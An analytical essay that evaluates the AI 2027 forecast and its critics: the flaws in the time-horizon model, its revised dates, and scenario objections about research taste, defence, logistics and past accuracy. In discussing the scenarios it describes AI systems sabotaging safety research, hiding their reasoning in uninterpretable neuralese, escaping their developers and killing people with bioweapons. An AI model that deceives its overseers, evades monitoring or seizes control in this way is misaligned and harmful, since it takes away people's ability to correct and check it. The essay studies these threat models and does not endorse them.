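Neither model produced the forecast's best-known graph. The graph, in a note to *AI 2027*, shows horizons rising through past AI systems to the superhuman coder of March 2027. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15 percent easier, but the models use 10 percent. The original version also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. Lifland told titotal that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. He then compared it with simulated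 runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that it didn't represent them. Alexander and Kokotajlo had posted new AI results beside the curve as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo warned that it was "way too early to call".

Lifland and Kokotajlo later found that, because of another bug, the curve didn't match its caption either. They apologised, but pointed out that the curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model. New results near the curve were therefore ahead of a typical run, and the mistake had understated their case. This is a fair point, but readers who took the curve for the model's output couldn't have known it.

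titotal's broader argument was that METR's 11 data points fit many different futures. Six curves illustrate this, each with a plausible story about which points to trust.

| Curve | Passes Jurkovic's threshold | Passes Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% quicker | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve with Jurkovic's settings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant doubling at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
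| Gentler acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Constant doubling at METR's long-term pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that stops at 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of these and didn't consider them equally likely. Lifland and Kokotajlo said they liked this part of the critique and would happily have run it on their own blog. Mowshowitz agreed that the forecast should have included more uncertainty, but added that this goes both ways, since progress could also be faster than the central estimate.

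### Reasons to expect acceleration

If the data aren't enough to tell which curve is right, the date depends on whether there are good reasons to expect acceleration. Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that companies were now releasing models sooner after training them, and counted this in favour of a superexponential trend. titotal showed that it counts against one. If companies used to hold models back for longer, they built the older ones earlier than the graph shows, so progress since then has been slower than it looks. Lifland withdrew the argument.

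They also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, particularly for AIs, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. Mowshowitz found the argument convincing for tasks beyond a certain length, since someone who can reliably sustain an effort for a year has solved most of the problems of sustaining it for ten.

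Lifland later tested the curve against his intuition by estimating how hard different jumps would be, without first checking what his answers implied. Comparing his estimates for jumps measured in hours with those for the same jumps in weeks implied that each doubling gets about 7 percent easier, while comparing weeks with years implied about 30 percent. He concluded that his curve bends too sharply at short horizons compared with long ones, but kept it because he hadn't found a better one that was as simple. He thus conceded part of titotal's complaint that the choice of curve was arbitrary.

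Lifland and Kokotajlo's most ambitious argument for accelerating growth comes from METR's own paper. An AI that can complete every task an expert can, at the required success rate, has an infinite time horizon by definition, and steady doubling can never reach infinity. titotal thought an infinite horizon made little sense, because it would mean doing a task that takes a human forever. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the measure compares AIs with people, so an AI only has to succeed often enough at tasks of every length that people can do. Their reply makes an infinite horizon less strange, but it doesn't show when growth would become faster than steady doubling. They accept that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite. A superhuman coder in 2027 is much more likely if the acceleration starts early. Lifland says that anyone who rules out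 this kind of acceleration but accepts the rest of the model should still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at slightly more than 10 percent.

### What the corrections changed

Lifland first replied to titotal in a comment, writing on Kokotajlo's behalf as well as his own. He accepted that the graph was misleading, that the argument about release dates was wrong, and that the RE-Bench dates fitted badly with the trend in time horizons. He also agreed that the supplement should have explained more clearly that the forecasters had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement, and that even the "exponential" curve bends upwards once AI speeds up research. The team paid titotal $500 under a programme that rewards people for finding errors. Lifland originally wrote that the critique wouldn't significantly change the team's overall median, but later added that it might.

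He didn't accept that the forecast had failed. The models he had revised in May put the median arrival of a superhuman coder in 2029 and 2030, but still gave a 25 to 40 percent chance of one by the end of 2027. He argued that forecasters have to estimate important factors even when they have little data, and should adjust a fitted trend when they have reason to think it is wrong. He called the model the "least bad" one and said that publishing it let others inspect the team's reasoning and improve on it. The critique supports this last argument, because it identified problems that no reviewer had raised before publication.

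Peter Johnson, who also received $500, suggested or inspired the changes in the May update. These included the largest single correction, a better treatment of diminishing returns (the tendency for each further advance in software to require more research). Lifland found that this moved the time-horizon median 13 months later and the benchmarks-and-gaps median 8 months later. Fixing everything that titotal and Johnson had found, along with a few smaller problems, moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

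A superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was therefore no longer more likely than not, even in the model that had favoured it most. titotal also showed that past data didn't single out the superexponential curve and that the RE-Bench fit had no effect on the simulation. But the critique didn't show that a 2027 date was very unlikely. Five of titotal's six curves pass both thresholds by 2035, and three pass Jurkovic's by mid-2027. The corrected 30 percent estimate also isn't an independent check on the story, because it depends on many of the same guesses about thresholds, gaps and acceleration.

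### Judgement in the form of a calculation

titotal's strongest complaint was about how people used the model. In physics, titotal wrote, a model needs a strong theoretical basis or a good match with data before anyone bases decisions on it, and this one had neither. People were nevertheless making life decisions because of *AI 2027*. titotal recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty and declined to offer another forecast.

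Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that people can't avoid assumptions about when advanced AI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school can estimate the chance that AI will make the degree worthless, or can ignore the question, which amounts to assuming that such AI is far away. One writer on AI governance accepted titotal's technical points but argued that doing nothing is also a bet in policy, where the best plan if AI arrives in three years may be very different from the best plan if it takes thirty, and there may be no good compromise. The same writer thought that most of the personal decisions people had mentioned, such as saving less or delaying having children for a few years, were reasonable precautions.

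These replies show that people need some estimate, but not that they need this model. A formal model can be worse than none if its precision gives a mistaken view more authority. In the discussion of titotal's critique, one commenter cited the economics paper *Growth in a Time of Debt*. Politicians used it to justify austerity in Europe, but it became much less convincing after others corrected a spreadsheet error.

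Mowshowitz thought titotal held the forecast to a standard suited to landing on the moon. He accepted several of the criticisms but thought they changed the likely dates without changing the basic picture. He would also have left the detailed list of gaps out of the final calculation and used it only to inform his intuition. On the forum LessWrong, Thane Ruthenis argued that forecasters who choose a sensitive formula and then pick the settings that feel right might as well draw the graph by hand. He still gave some weight to the intuitions of people with a good record, but considered them a completely different kind of evidence from a trend that continues by itself.

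dynomight, in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, also began with the technical questions, such as which superexponential curve is best, and ended up asking how much the mathematics contributed. The blogger's account of the classic way to forecast has two steps: think hard, then make up some numbers. Lifland and Jurkovic made up numbers too, but for the parts of the question, and let a program combine them.

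The program made the forecasters' assumptions visible enough for titotal and Johnson to find mistakes, which they couldn't have done with only a statement that 2027 felt right. Building it also helped change Kokotajlo's mind about the date before publication. But its answer couldn't be more reliable than the guesses that went into it, and readers needed to know how many of the inputs were guesses.

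*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* (April 2025) gave reasons for many of its figures but did not prominently warn that the result depended on intuition. Lifland had thought this dependence was obvious. After the critique, he hesitated to add a warning because he feared that some readers would then dismiss the forecast as useless, and he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

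### The models that replaced them

The team released a new model the same month. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* models did, in large part because its estimate of AI's help before that point is lower. It has no RE-Bench step, and its simulation starts in 2012 so that anyone can compare its results with the past. It keeps the superexponential formula, with a median reduction of 8 percent in the time each successive doubling takes.

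In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasting. Nobody knows what horizon full automation requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and small disagreements about the shape of the trend lead to very different dates. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers. All three methods gave similar dates. The milestone had also changed to an "automated coder" so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Assuming that companies go as fast as the technology allows, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030.

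They prefer the uplift method, which in its simplest form needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes coding 2 times as fast, that the part of this figure above 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months,

or until May 2028. The end point matters less than it did with time horizons, since an uplift of 32 instead of 20 would add only three or four months.

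The starting point matters more and is hard to measure. METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in one study but thinks that is too low. Anthropic staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, the automated coder would arrive in September 2027 if the uplift started at 4, but would be delayed until May 2029 if it started at 1.2.

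## Which technical objections reach a scenario's main claims?

A technical objection reaches a scenario's main claims if replacing the disputed part with a realistic alternative means the conclusion no longer follows. Many well-known objections to *AI 2027* don't meet this test, including those about its invented jargon, its committee and its bioweapons. The ones that meet it concern whether AIs can learn to do work that no program can grade, whether one AI could get far ahead of all the others, and how fast anyone can build factories.

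Defenders of scenarios complain that arguments over details crowd out discussion of the main claims. For example, a critic hears that an AI might kill people with a virus, answers that governments would close the airports, and thinks that settles the matter. The defender then suggests another weapon and the critic another countermeasure, and they never discuss whether people could stop a much more capable AI at all. Arguments about dates can have the same effect. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, noticed that most critics of *AI 2027* concentrated on how soon its AIs would arrive. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he instead asks whether the scenario's ending would follow even if the AIs arrived on time.

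### The replacement test

To apply the test, a reader states the scenario's conclusion, replaces the disputed part with the nearest alternative that a critic would find realistic, and works out what would happen next. If the alternative didn't have to be the nearest one, a defender could pick whatever saves the story, and a critic could pick something that changes everything else too.

The conclusion of *AI 2027*'s race ending is roughly that AI automates AI research, competition leaves people too little time to check whether the new systems are safe, and humans lose control. The table sorts the story's main parts by how that conclusion would change if an objection to each part were right.

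| Part of the story | Kind | Nearest realistic alternative | Does the conclusion survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | Structural | Experiments and computing power keep progress near its old pace | No |
| AIs learn work that no program can mark | Structural | AIs excel at code but choose experiments badly | Probably not |
| Training produces goals nobody intended | Structural | Training mostly produces the intended goals | No |
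| People can't read the AIs' reasoning | Structural | AIs reason in mostly honest English | Much less likely |
| One AI system overpowers all defences | Structural | Several owners have AIs of similar strength | Less likely |
| A superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 | Timing | It arrives in 2030 | Yes, unless people use the extra years well |
| AIs go from research engineer to better than all humans in a year | Timing | They take five years | Uncertain |
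| China steals Agent-2 | Illustrative | DeepCent catches up by itself | Yes |
| A committee votes 6–4 to continue | Illustrative | The chief executive decides alone | Yes |
| The AI uses biological weapons | Illustrative | It uses drones, or leaves people alive but powerless | Yes |

Timing assumptions need their own category because only a large change to them is likely to alter the ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that AI's progress from the level of a research engineer to better than all humans, which takes most of 2027 in the story, could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. If it took five years, a rival two months behind would be much less of a threat, and the committee would have less reason to fear a pause.

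How much a technical objection matters also depends on the scenario's conclusion. The bioweapons are an illustrative detail if the conclusion is that humans lose control. An objection to them matters much more if the conclusion is that almost everyone dies by 2030, because the AI then needs some quick way to kill people.

### Neuralese and the missing mechanism

Marcus mocks "neuralese recurrence" ("whatever that is"), the breakthrough behind Agent-3, and compares it to the positronic brains of *Star Trek*. He also complains that the story never explains how each agent leads to the next.

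Kokotajlo and colleagues do explain neuralese. A language model normally carries its reasoning forward by writing tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it can choose among 100,000 tokens, each one holds log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits of information. Inside the model, each step produces a list of several thousand numbers. Neuralese means feeding that list back into the model, which could pass on over 1,000 times as much information as a token. Researchers at Meta published a version in 2024. Kokotajlo and colleagues guessed that the leading companies hadn't adopted it because it makes training less efficient. In training, an ordinary model can predict every word of a known sentence at once, while a model with neuralese has to go one word at a time. They expected the benefits to outweigh this loss of efficiency by April 2027.

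If that doesn't happen, they suggest that companies might train AIs to think in an efficient artificial language, or to write English that only looks harmless, and the rest of the story could still happen. Evidence that the AIs will still reason in honest English would therefore be a more serious objection than Marcus's joke about the word, which is a quibble.

Marcus's point about training data is more serious. Agent-3 learns through a cycle called iterated distillation and amplification. The company first uses extra computing power on a problem, for example by running many attempts and keeping the best (amplification). It then trains a new model to reach the same result quickly (distillation), and repeats the cycle. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, learned this way. The method works well when a program can check the answer, as it can in Go, mathematics and much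 of coding. Marcus points out that nobody knows how to generate and check examples of what would happen in a drone war between India and Pakistan, or what a 30 percent tariff would do to the world economy.

Kokotajlo and colleagues deal with this in one sentence, which says that the models of early 2027 have become good enough at checking "more subjective things". If they haven't, OpenBrain could still get its superhuman coder, because it can test code automatically, but the AIs might remain poor at research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. In the story, superhuman coders alone speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because coding is only one of the limits on research. The fiftyfold speedup of September 2027 needs AIs that are also better researchers than any human. Without them, people would keep directing the work and have far more time to notice a problem.

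If correct, this objection would change the conclusion, and evidence about research taste could settle it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues extended the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line and projected that an AI could replace a company's human researchers by the end of 2027. If Marcus is right about the training data, the improvement should slow down before then.

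### A software developer's list

In *Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’*, a software developer who admires the scenario divides a long list of objections into core disagreements and minor details. Under the replacement test, some of the objections would switch categories.

One core disagreement is over the scenario's claim that in early 2026 Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. The developer asks why the figure isn't 10 percent, since programmers can already write features quickly and the hard part is knowing which ones to write. A 10 percent speedup would delay the later steps, and if organisations could never gain much more than that from AI, there would be no takeoff.

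Recent evidence weakens this objection. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland's team calculates from this that AI alone sped up progress 1.7-fold, which it puts five months ahead of the story's timeline.

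The developer also doubts that one company would dominate. A commenter replied that OpenBrain is just a name for whichever company leads. If three companies were tied, the race would be at least as intense, so the race ending would still be plausible. The slowdown ending would be less plausible, because it depends on OpenBrain having a lead that lets it stop and retrain its AI.

Other objections are minor. The developer has never seen the White House find a problem, pick ten people and hold a vote within a month, but a president could make the same decision by asking nine advisers and following the majority. The developer also thinks Agent-2 would be too expensive to copy itself onto many servers, while the commenter estimated that it would need only about a ten-millionth of the world's AI chips. Agent-2 never escapes in the story, so this disagreement doesn't affect the scenario's main claims.

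But one detail on the minor list may affect the scenario's main claims. The developer expects companies to run AI as separate jobs that finish after a few hours, because software with its own lasting memory and identity would be wasteful, and says this doesn't affect the scenario much. Yet in the scenario, Agent-4's copies sabotage safety research over weeks in pursuit of a shared aim. That would be much harder for separate jobs with no common memory, unless training had given each of them the same aim and they could recognise each other's work.

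### Could defenders keep up?

Buterin argues that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. This is hard to reconcile with the story's forecast that medicine will have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He thinks a civilisation with such medicine could also protect itself against a virus.

Buterin combines three defences against airborne disease. Cleaner air reduces transmission by a factor of 4, tests that quickly detect infection by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an eighteenfold reduction would bring the number to one or fewer, and the outbreak would stop growing. But Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined reduction, and at 10 measles would still spread,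 as might a virus designed to be more contagious. He doesn't need a perfect defence, though, because even a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position.

All of this holds only if the AI does not control every local police force and army, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and cannot talk people out of defending themselves. Buterin is optimistic about defending against hacking, because developers with equally capable tools could find the bugs in their software before releasing it. He wants people to have their own AI, loyal to them, to protect them from persuasion.

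His figures for air filters wouldn't matter if the AI chose another weapon, and he admits that they don't cover insect-sized drones or mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise). His broader objection is to the claim that nobody else has an AI strong enough to resist, and it would apply whatever weapon the AI chose.

Buterin expects the world's second-strongest AI to protect people from the strongest, but whether it could depends on the speed of takeoff. In *AI 2027*, AIs make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a rival two months behind is more than eight years behind at the old pace. The Chinese AI that might have been that rival also makes a deal with Agent-5. With a slower takeoff and several independent owners, Buterin's defences look much more realistic. He accepts that defence fails when one developer gets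 very far ahead. For that reason he favours slowing superintelligence down, as *AI 2027* does, but he also wants to spread AI capabilities widely and thinks it dangerous to help one well-meaning company or country win.

### Boats, chips and robot factories

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that machines could become more intelligent than people and have goals of their own. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), Kaveh complains that writers of extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and then cover the extinction itself in two or three vague paragraphs. In *AI 2027*, the AI kills people because they are in the way of its factories and solar panels, so it must already have built an enormous number of both. Kaveh argues that moving the materials would take a long time, and that no one could prepare a coordinated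 worldwide attack unnoticed.

The engineer George Hotz, whose company makes a device about as complex as a phone, writes in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026) that human speed is usually not what delays such work. He describes suppliers sending the wrong part, chips warping in the oven, a factory needing three months to make a chip, and a boat from China taking three weeks however intelligent the buyer is.

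How much this matters depends on how quickly robots could build more robots. An AI that started with a million robots and needed ten billion would have to double their number about 13.3 times (log₂ 10,000). The race ending has about 30 months between superintelligence in December 2027 and the killing in mid-2030, so each doubling could take at most about 2.3 months. If each took a year, the build-out would last until 2041.

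Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for this kind of estimate. Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, thinks forecasters have put much effort into how capable AIs might become but have neglected how hard particular technologies are to build. It recommends choosing one technology, stating what the AIs can do, and estimating how long they would need to build it. It knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot workers and found that it could double within weeks. That would be fast enough for the story, but Binder assumes the robots already exist, and the first few million would have to come from factories like the ones Hotz deals with.

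Slow logistics would therefore count heavily against extinction by 2030. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also tells his readers not to worry about extinction by then. Slow logistics count for less against loss of control, because by 2030 in the race ending, the AI already has the government's trust and could wait until 2041 for its robots. In the meantime it would need people to run power stations and ports, which gives them some power over it and a chance to discover its plans. But slow shipping doesn't explain why a patient AI would still fail, so it isn't enough to support Kaveh's "probably ever".

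### Predicting the ending without the path

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an ending can be predictable even when the path to it isn't, so they think the search for a realistic method of killing misses the point. Someone playing chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Similarly, everyone knows that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, though nobody can predict the motion of each molecule.

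Yudkowsky had stated the conclusion before, in a 2023 article for *Time*, where he wrote that the most likely result of building such an AI is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". In *red teaming existential risk from ai*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replies that most doomsday scenarios pile one assumption on another. This is a good objection to a scenario that follows a single path. It doesn't refute the claim that many paths lead to the same outcome, but that claim still has premises. A review excerpted in Briefly's *Why AI Won't (Plausibly) Kill Everyone* restates the book's case as a series of steps, starting with the arrival of superintelligence and then machines developing wants of their own.

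The book also contains an invented story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that made it and spreads a disease that makes people dependent on AI for treatment. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers not to expect events to go this way. Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog, found the story less convincing than the rest because Sable becomes dangerous through a sudden leap in ability. The philosopher William MacAskill also objected to the book's reliance on such a leap. If progress is gradual, researchers can study weaker AIs, and get help from them, before anyone builds one that could take over. This objection applies to the book's argument as well as its story, because gradual progress would give people a chance to learn from failures that don't kill them.

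The chess analogy is convincing because Stockfish has won a huge number of games, under fixed rules, with the same pieces as its opponent. With only a king, Stockfish couldn't beat a beginner. So the analogy supports the conclusion only if a superintelligence starts with enough resources or can get them before people react. Kaveh rejects the comparison for this reason and says it leaves out how much the physical world slows every plan down.

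Instead of predicting a superintelligence's moves, Epoch AI suggests asking what a billion AIs could build if each were at least as good as the top human experts. If engineers can show that these AIs could build some weapon within a few years, then smarter AIs could build it too. If the billion couldn't, the question about smarter ones stays open, but at least the two sides know what they disagree about. Similar reasoning worked in 1903, when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one got to space. Epoch admits that it picked successful examples. These also worked because of known physics, and nobody has a comparable equation for what intelligence can do.

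### If failed details don't count

Critics have a strong reply. If a scenario's writers say that no failed detail counts against their conclusion, they can't count successful or vivid details in its favour. Readers who became more worried because of Agent-4's sabotage or Sable's escape would then have to discard the added worry. That would leave only the general claim that very capable AI might escape human control, which no event in 2027 could refute. Yet Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a detailed story partly so that people could check it later.

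Probability theory supports the critics on this. Let C be the general claim and D a detail. The probability of C is an average over the two ways D can turn out:

P(C) = P(D) × P(C | D) + P(not D) × P(C | not D)

If D failing would not change the probability of C, D coming true cannot change it either. Suppose C has a probability of 30 percent and D of 20 percent, and that D coming true would raise C to 50 percent. Then D failing must lower C to 25 percent, because 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 25 = 30.

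The same calculation also explains why defenders dismiss single mistakes. They expected D to fail, so its failure lowers the probability of C by only 5 points, while its success would have raised it by 20. But if five such details all fail, and they are independent once we know whether C is true, the probability of C falls from 30 to about 11 percent. A writer who replaces each failed detail and keeps the same confidence in C is making a mistake, even if every replacement is reasonable by itself.

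Writers can avoid this by saying in advance which results would change their minds. *AI 2027* does so by stating that readable reasoning would make its story more optimistic. The November 2026 update is less specific. In it, Lifland and colleagues warn of possible errors but think it "very unlikely that they undermine the high level conclusions". They may be right, since several of their methods give similar dates. But they also name METR's report as the biggest single reason for their change of view, so an error there would matter most.

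The counter-charge doesn't justify the rule, proposed by the newsletter Faster, Please!, that one absurd premise makes a whole scenario absurd. The rule holds only for structural claims, those the rest of the scenario depends on. If a detail like the committee's vote turns out wrong, the writers lose only as much credibility as they would have gained had it been right, weighted by how likely they thought it was.

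### Slaughterbots

An earlier dispute concerns *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the Future of Life Institute and the AI researcher Stuart Russell released in November 2017 to support a ban on autonomous weapons. In the film, palm-sized drones recognise faces and kill their targets with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers use them against politicians and students, and a salesman boasts that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city.

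Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, replied in *IEEE Spectrum* the following month. He accepted that the technology was within reach but disputed four assumptions behind the plot: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments couldn't keep the drones from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise attacks on this scale. He pointed out that something as simple as chicken wire could stop a small drone. His objections are structural, because changing the drone's size or the choice of victims wouldn't answer them. Russell and three colleagues responded that the danger came from scale, since one person could launch any number of these weapons if none needed a pilot.

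Events since then have partly supported both sides. The war in Ukraine has made small explosive drones one of the main weapons of modern warfare, and Ukraine alone produced more than a million in 2024. Governments did mass-produce them, though for the battlefield. Scharre may have trusted governments too much, because in May 2025 a UN commission concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians around Kherson were crimes against humanity. He was right that defences would appear. Both armies jam radio signals and hang nets over roads, but many drones still get through.

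In the eight years after the film, however, no terrorist group killed a city's population with a swarm of drones. Most drones in Ukraine still had human pilots, although some could steer themselves over the last stretch when jamming cut the signal. The claim that made the film frightening, that one person could direct thousands of killings, therefore remained largely untested. People who say the war in Ukraine proved the film right are treating a matching detail as confirmation of its main claim.

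### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject *AI 2027*'s structural claims without arguing over its plot. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay also published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They treat inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt those products as separate steps. Electric motors took decades to make factories much more productive because owners first had to redesign the factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

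They also doubt that more intelligence automatically brings more power. They expect AI to do little better than trained people at tasks such as forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance and human resistance limit what any mind can achieve there. And they expect companies and governments to keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what an AI may do. If they are right, changing the plot would not make the race ending plausible.

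In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AIs must not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether strong AGI is close and how quickly it could change the world.

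Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about how technological change works, rather than about the technology itself. This fits much of the dispute, since people who study the same AI systems can still disagree about whether they will spread as electricity did or in an unprecedented way. But part of the dispute can be tested by measurement. *AI 2027*'s takeoff happens inside one company, which can adopt its own AI without waiting for customers, regulators or new factories. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence that research there has already sped up. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that estimate and still expect hospitals and power stations to take decades to change.

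## How accurate have AI scenarios been so far?

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario predicted AI's development well but its effects on politics and the internet poorly. Progress was slower than *AI 2027* predicted on most measurable things, at about 65 percent of the predicted pace during 2025 and about 75 percent by July 2026. Its most important predictions are about 2027, so it is too early to judge them.

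### The 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The story covers 2022 to 2026, and he wrote it one year at a time, as he and his co-authors later did with *AI 2027*. He expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from it.

Much of the technology in Kokotajlo's story came true. In the story's 2023, training the biggest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies earn the money back within about a year. By 2025, making models bigger is no longer fashionable. Companies get better answers by letting models run for longer, in "bureaucracies" of AI components that divide up the work. Developers now call these agent frameworks. Safety researchers set up situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, and get confusing results. Collier (2026) agrees that this happened a lot in 2025, in *Before he wrote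 AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo for *Asterisk*.

The story's largest miss was its prediction that governments and campaigns would use AI to steer public opinion on a huge scale by 2024. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "basically missed this". He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but the factories were late and the shortage got worse. He expected an AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in 2022. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then admitted some of these exceptions.

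The blog post *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) gives a more sober assessment, grading 35 predictions from the first three years of the story.

| Year in the story | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | **19** | **9** | **7** |

The post lists the last two totals as 8 and 6, but its rows add up to 9 and 7. The share of correct predictions fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024, as expected when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before. The evaluator thought the technical predictions did better than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated how capable AI would become.

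### The entry for 2026

The story's account of 2026 begins, "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned", and this has proved correct. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by early February, nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning over $2.5 billion a year. The story also describes a boom in AI shares without any acceleration in world economic growth, which is roughly what happened. In the story, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, but Kokotajlo told Collier that the true number was already in the billions.

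Kokotajlo was wrong about how companies would build the assistants. In the story, they learn by playing games, and part of their appeal is that they play video games with their users. But companies trained agents mostly on mathematics, coding and web research. He says he should have worked out the business side, because processing video is expensive and few people would pay for a chatbot that plays Minecraft. AIs did get better at games. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, but this was a test of its abilities, not a product.

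The political half of the entry fared worst. It divides the internet into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia, each with its own AI censorship. Elon Musk did buy Twitter, but many left-wing users stayed, and Kokotajlo counts the prediction as a failure. He gives himself partial credit for predicting that companies would start with chatbots that deny having feelings, and that the market would push them towards something more interesting. Companies did move away from flat denials, but Collier argues that Anthropic and xAI acted more out of conviction than in response to market demand.

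The published story also leaves out its most dramatic part, an unfinished draft for 2027 in which AIs take over the world. Kokotajlo disclosed this in a later note, where he also said that his median date for advanced AI had been about 2029 when he wrote the story. He wanted this on record because he thought many readers who expected such AI to be decades away had agreed with the story without noticing where it was heading. The story's good record up to 2026 therefore covers only the easier years of a longer forecast. If AIs don't take over in 2027, the draft will have been wrong about its most important event.

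### AI 2027's first year

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario with events. These are the main figures.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025, as a yearly rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
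| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon, against a typical model run with a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1 | 1.04 times the pace |
| 80 percent time horizon, against the curve in the published graph | 1 | 0.66 times the pace |

The last two rows support opposite conclusions from the same data. The published curve contained an error, so the typical run is the fairer test of what the forecasters believed. But most readers saw only the curve, and AI progress fell well behind it.

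Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the descriptive predictions in their scenario, AI 2027, to be on schedule. Companies advertised agents as personal assistants, and people were slow to adopt them. But in the scenario OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, while the real gap between the top American companies was at most about two months. AI 2027 also says that AIs in ordinary use no longer misbehave as badly as they did in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and Lifland and Kokotajlo weren't sure whether to count this against the prediction, because users had partly prompted it. They also admit that several of their correct statements were already true at publication.

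An earlier outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more generous. It found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and concluded that progress was about a month behind. That can't be right for SWE-bench, where the best score was still only 81 percent at the end of the year. A month is also a large delay for such a recent forecast, since an event that *AI 2027* expected five months after publication, but that took six, happened at 83 percent of the predicted speed.

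### How the authors calculate the pace

The pace measure divides actual progress by predicted progress. If a figure is predicted to reach some level in six months but takes nine, its pace is 6/9, or 0.67. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule.

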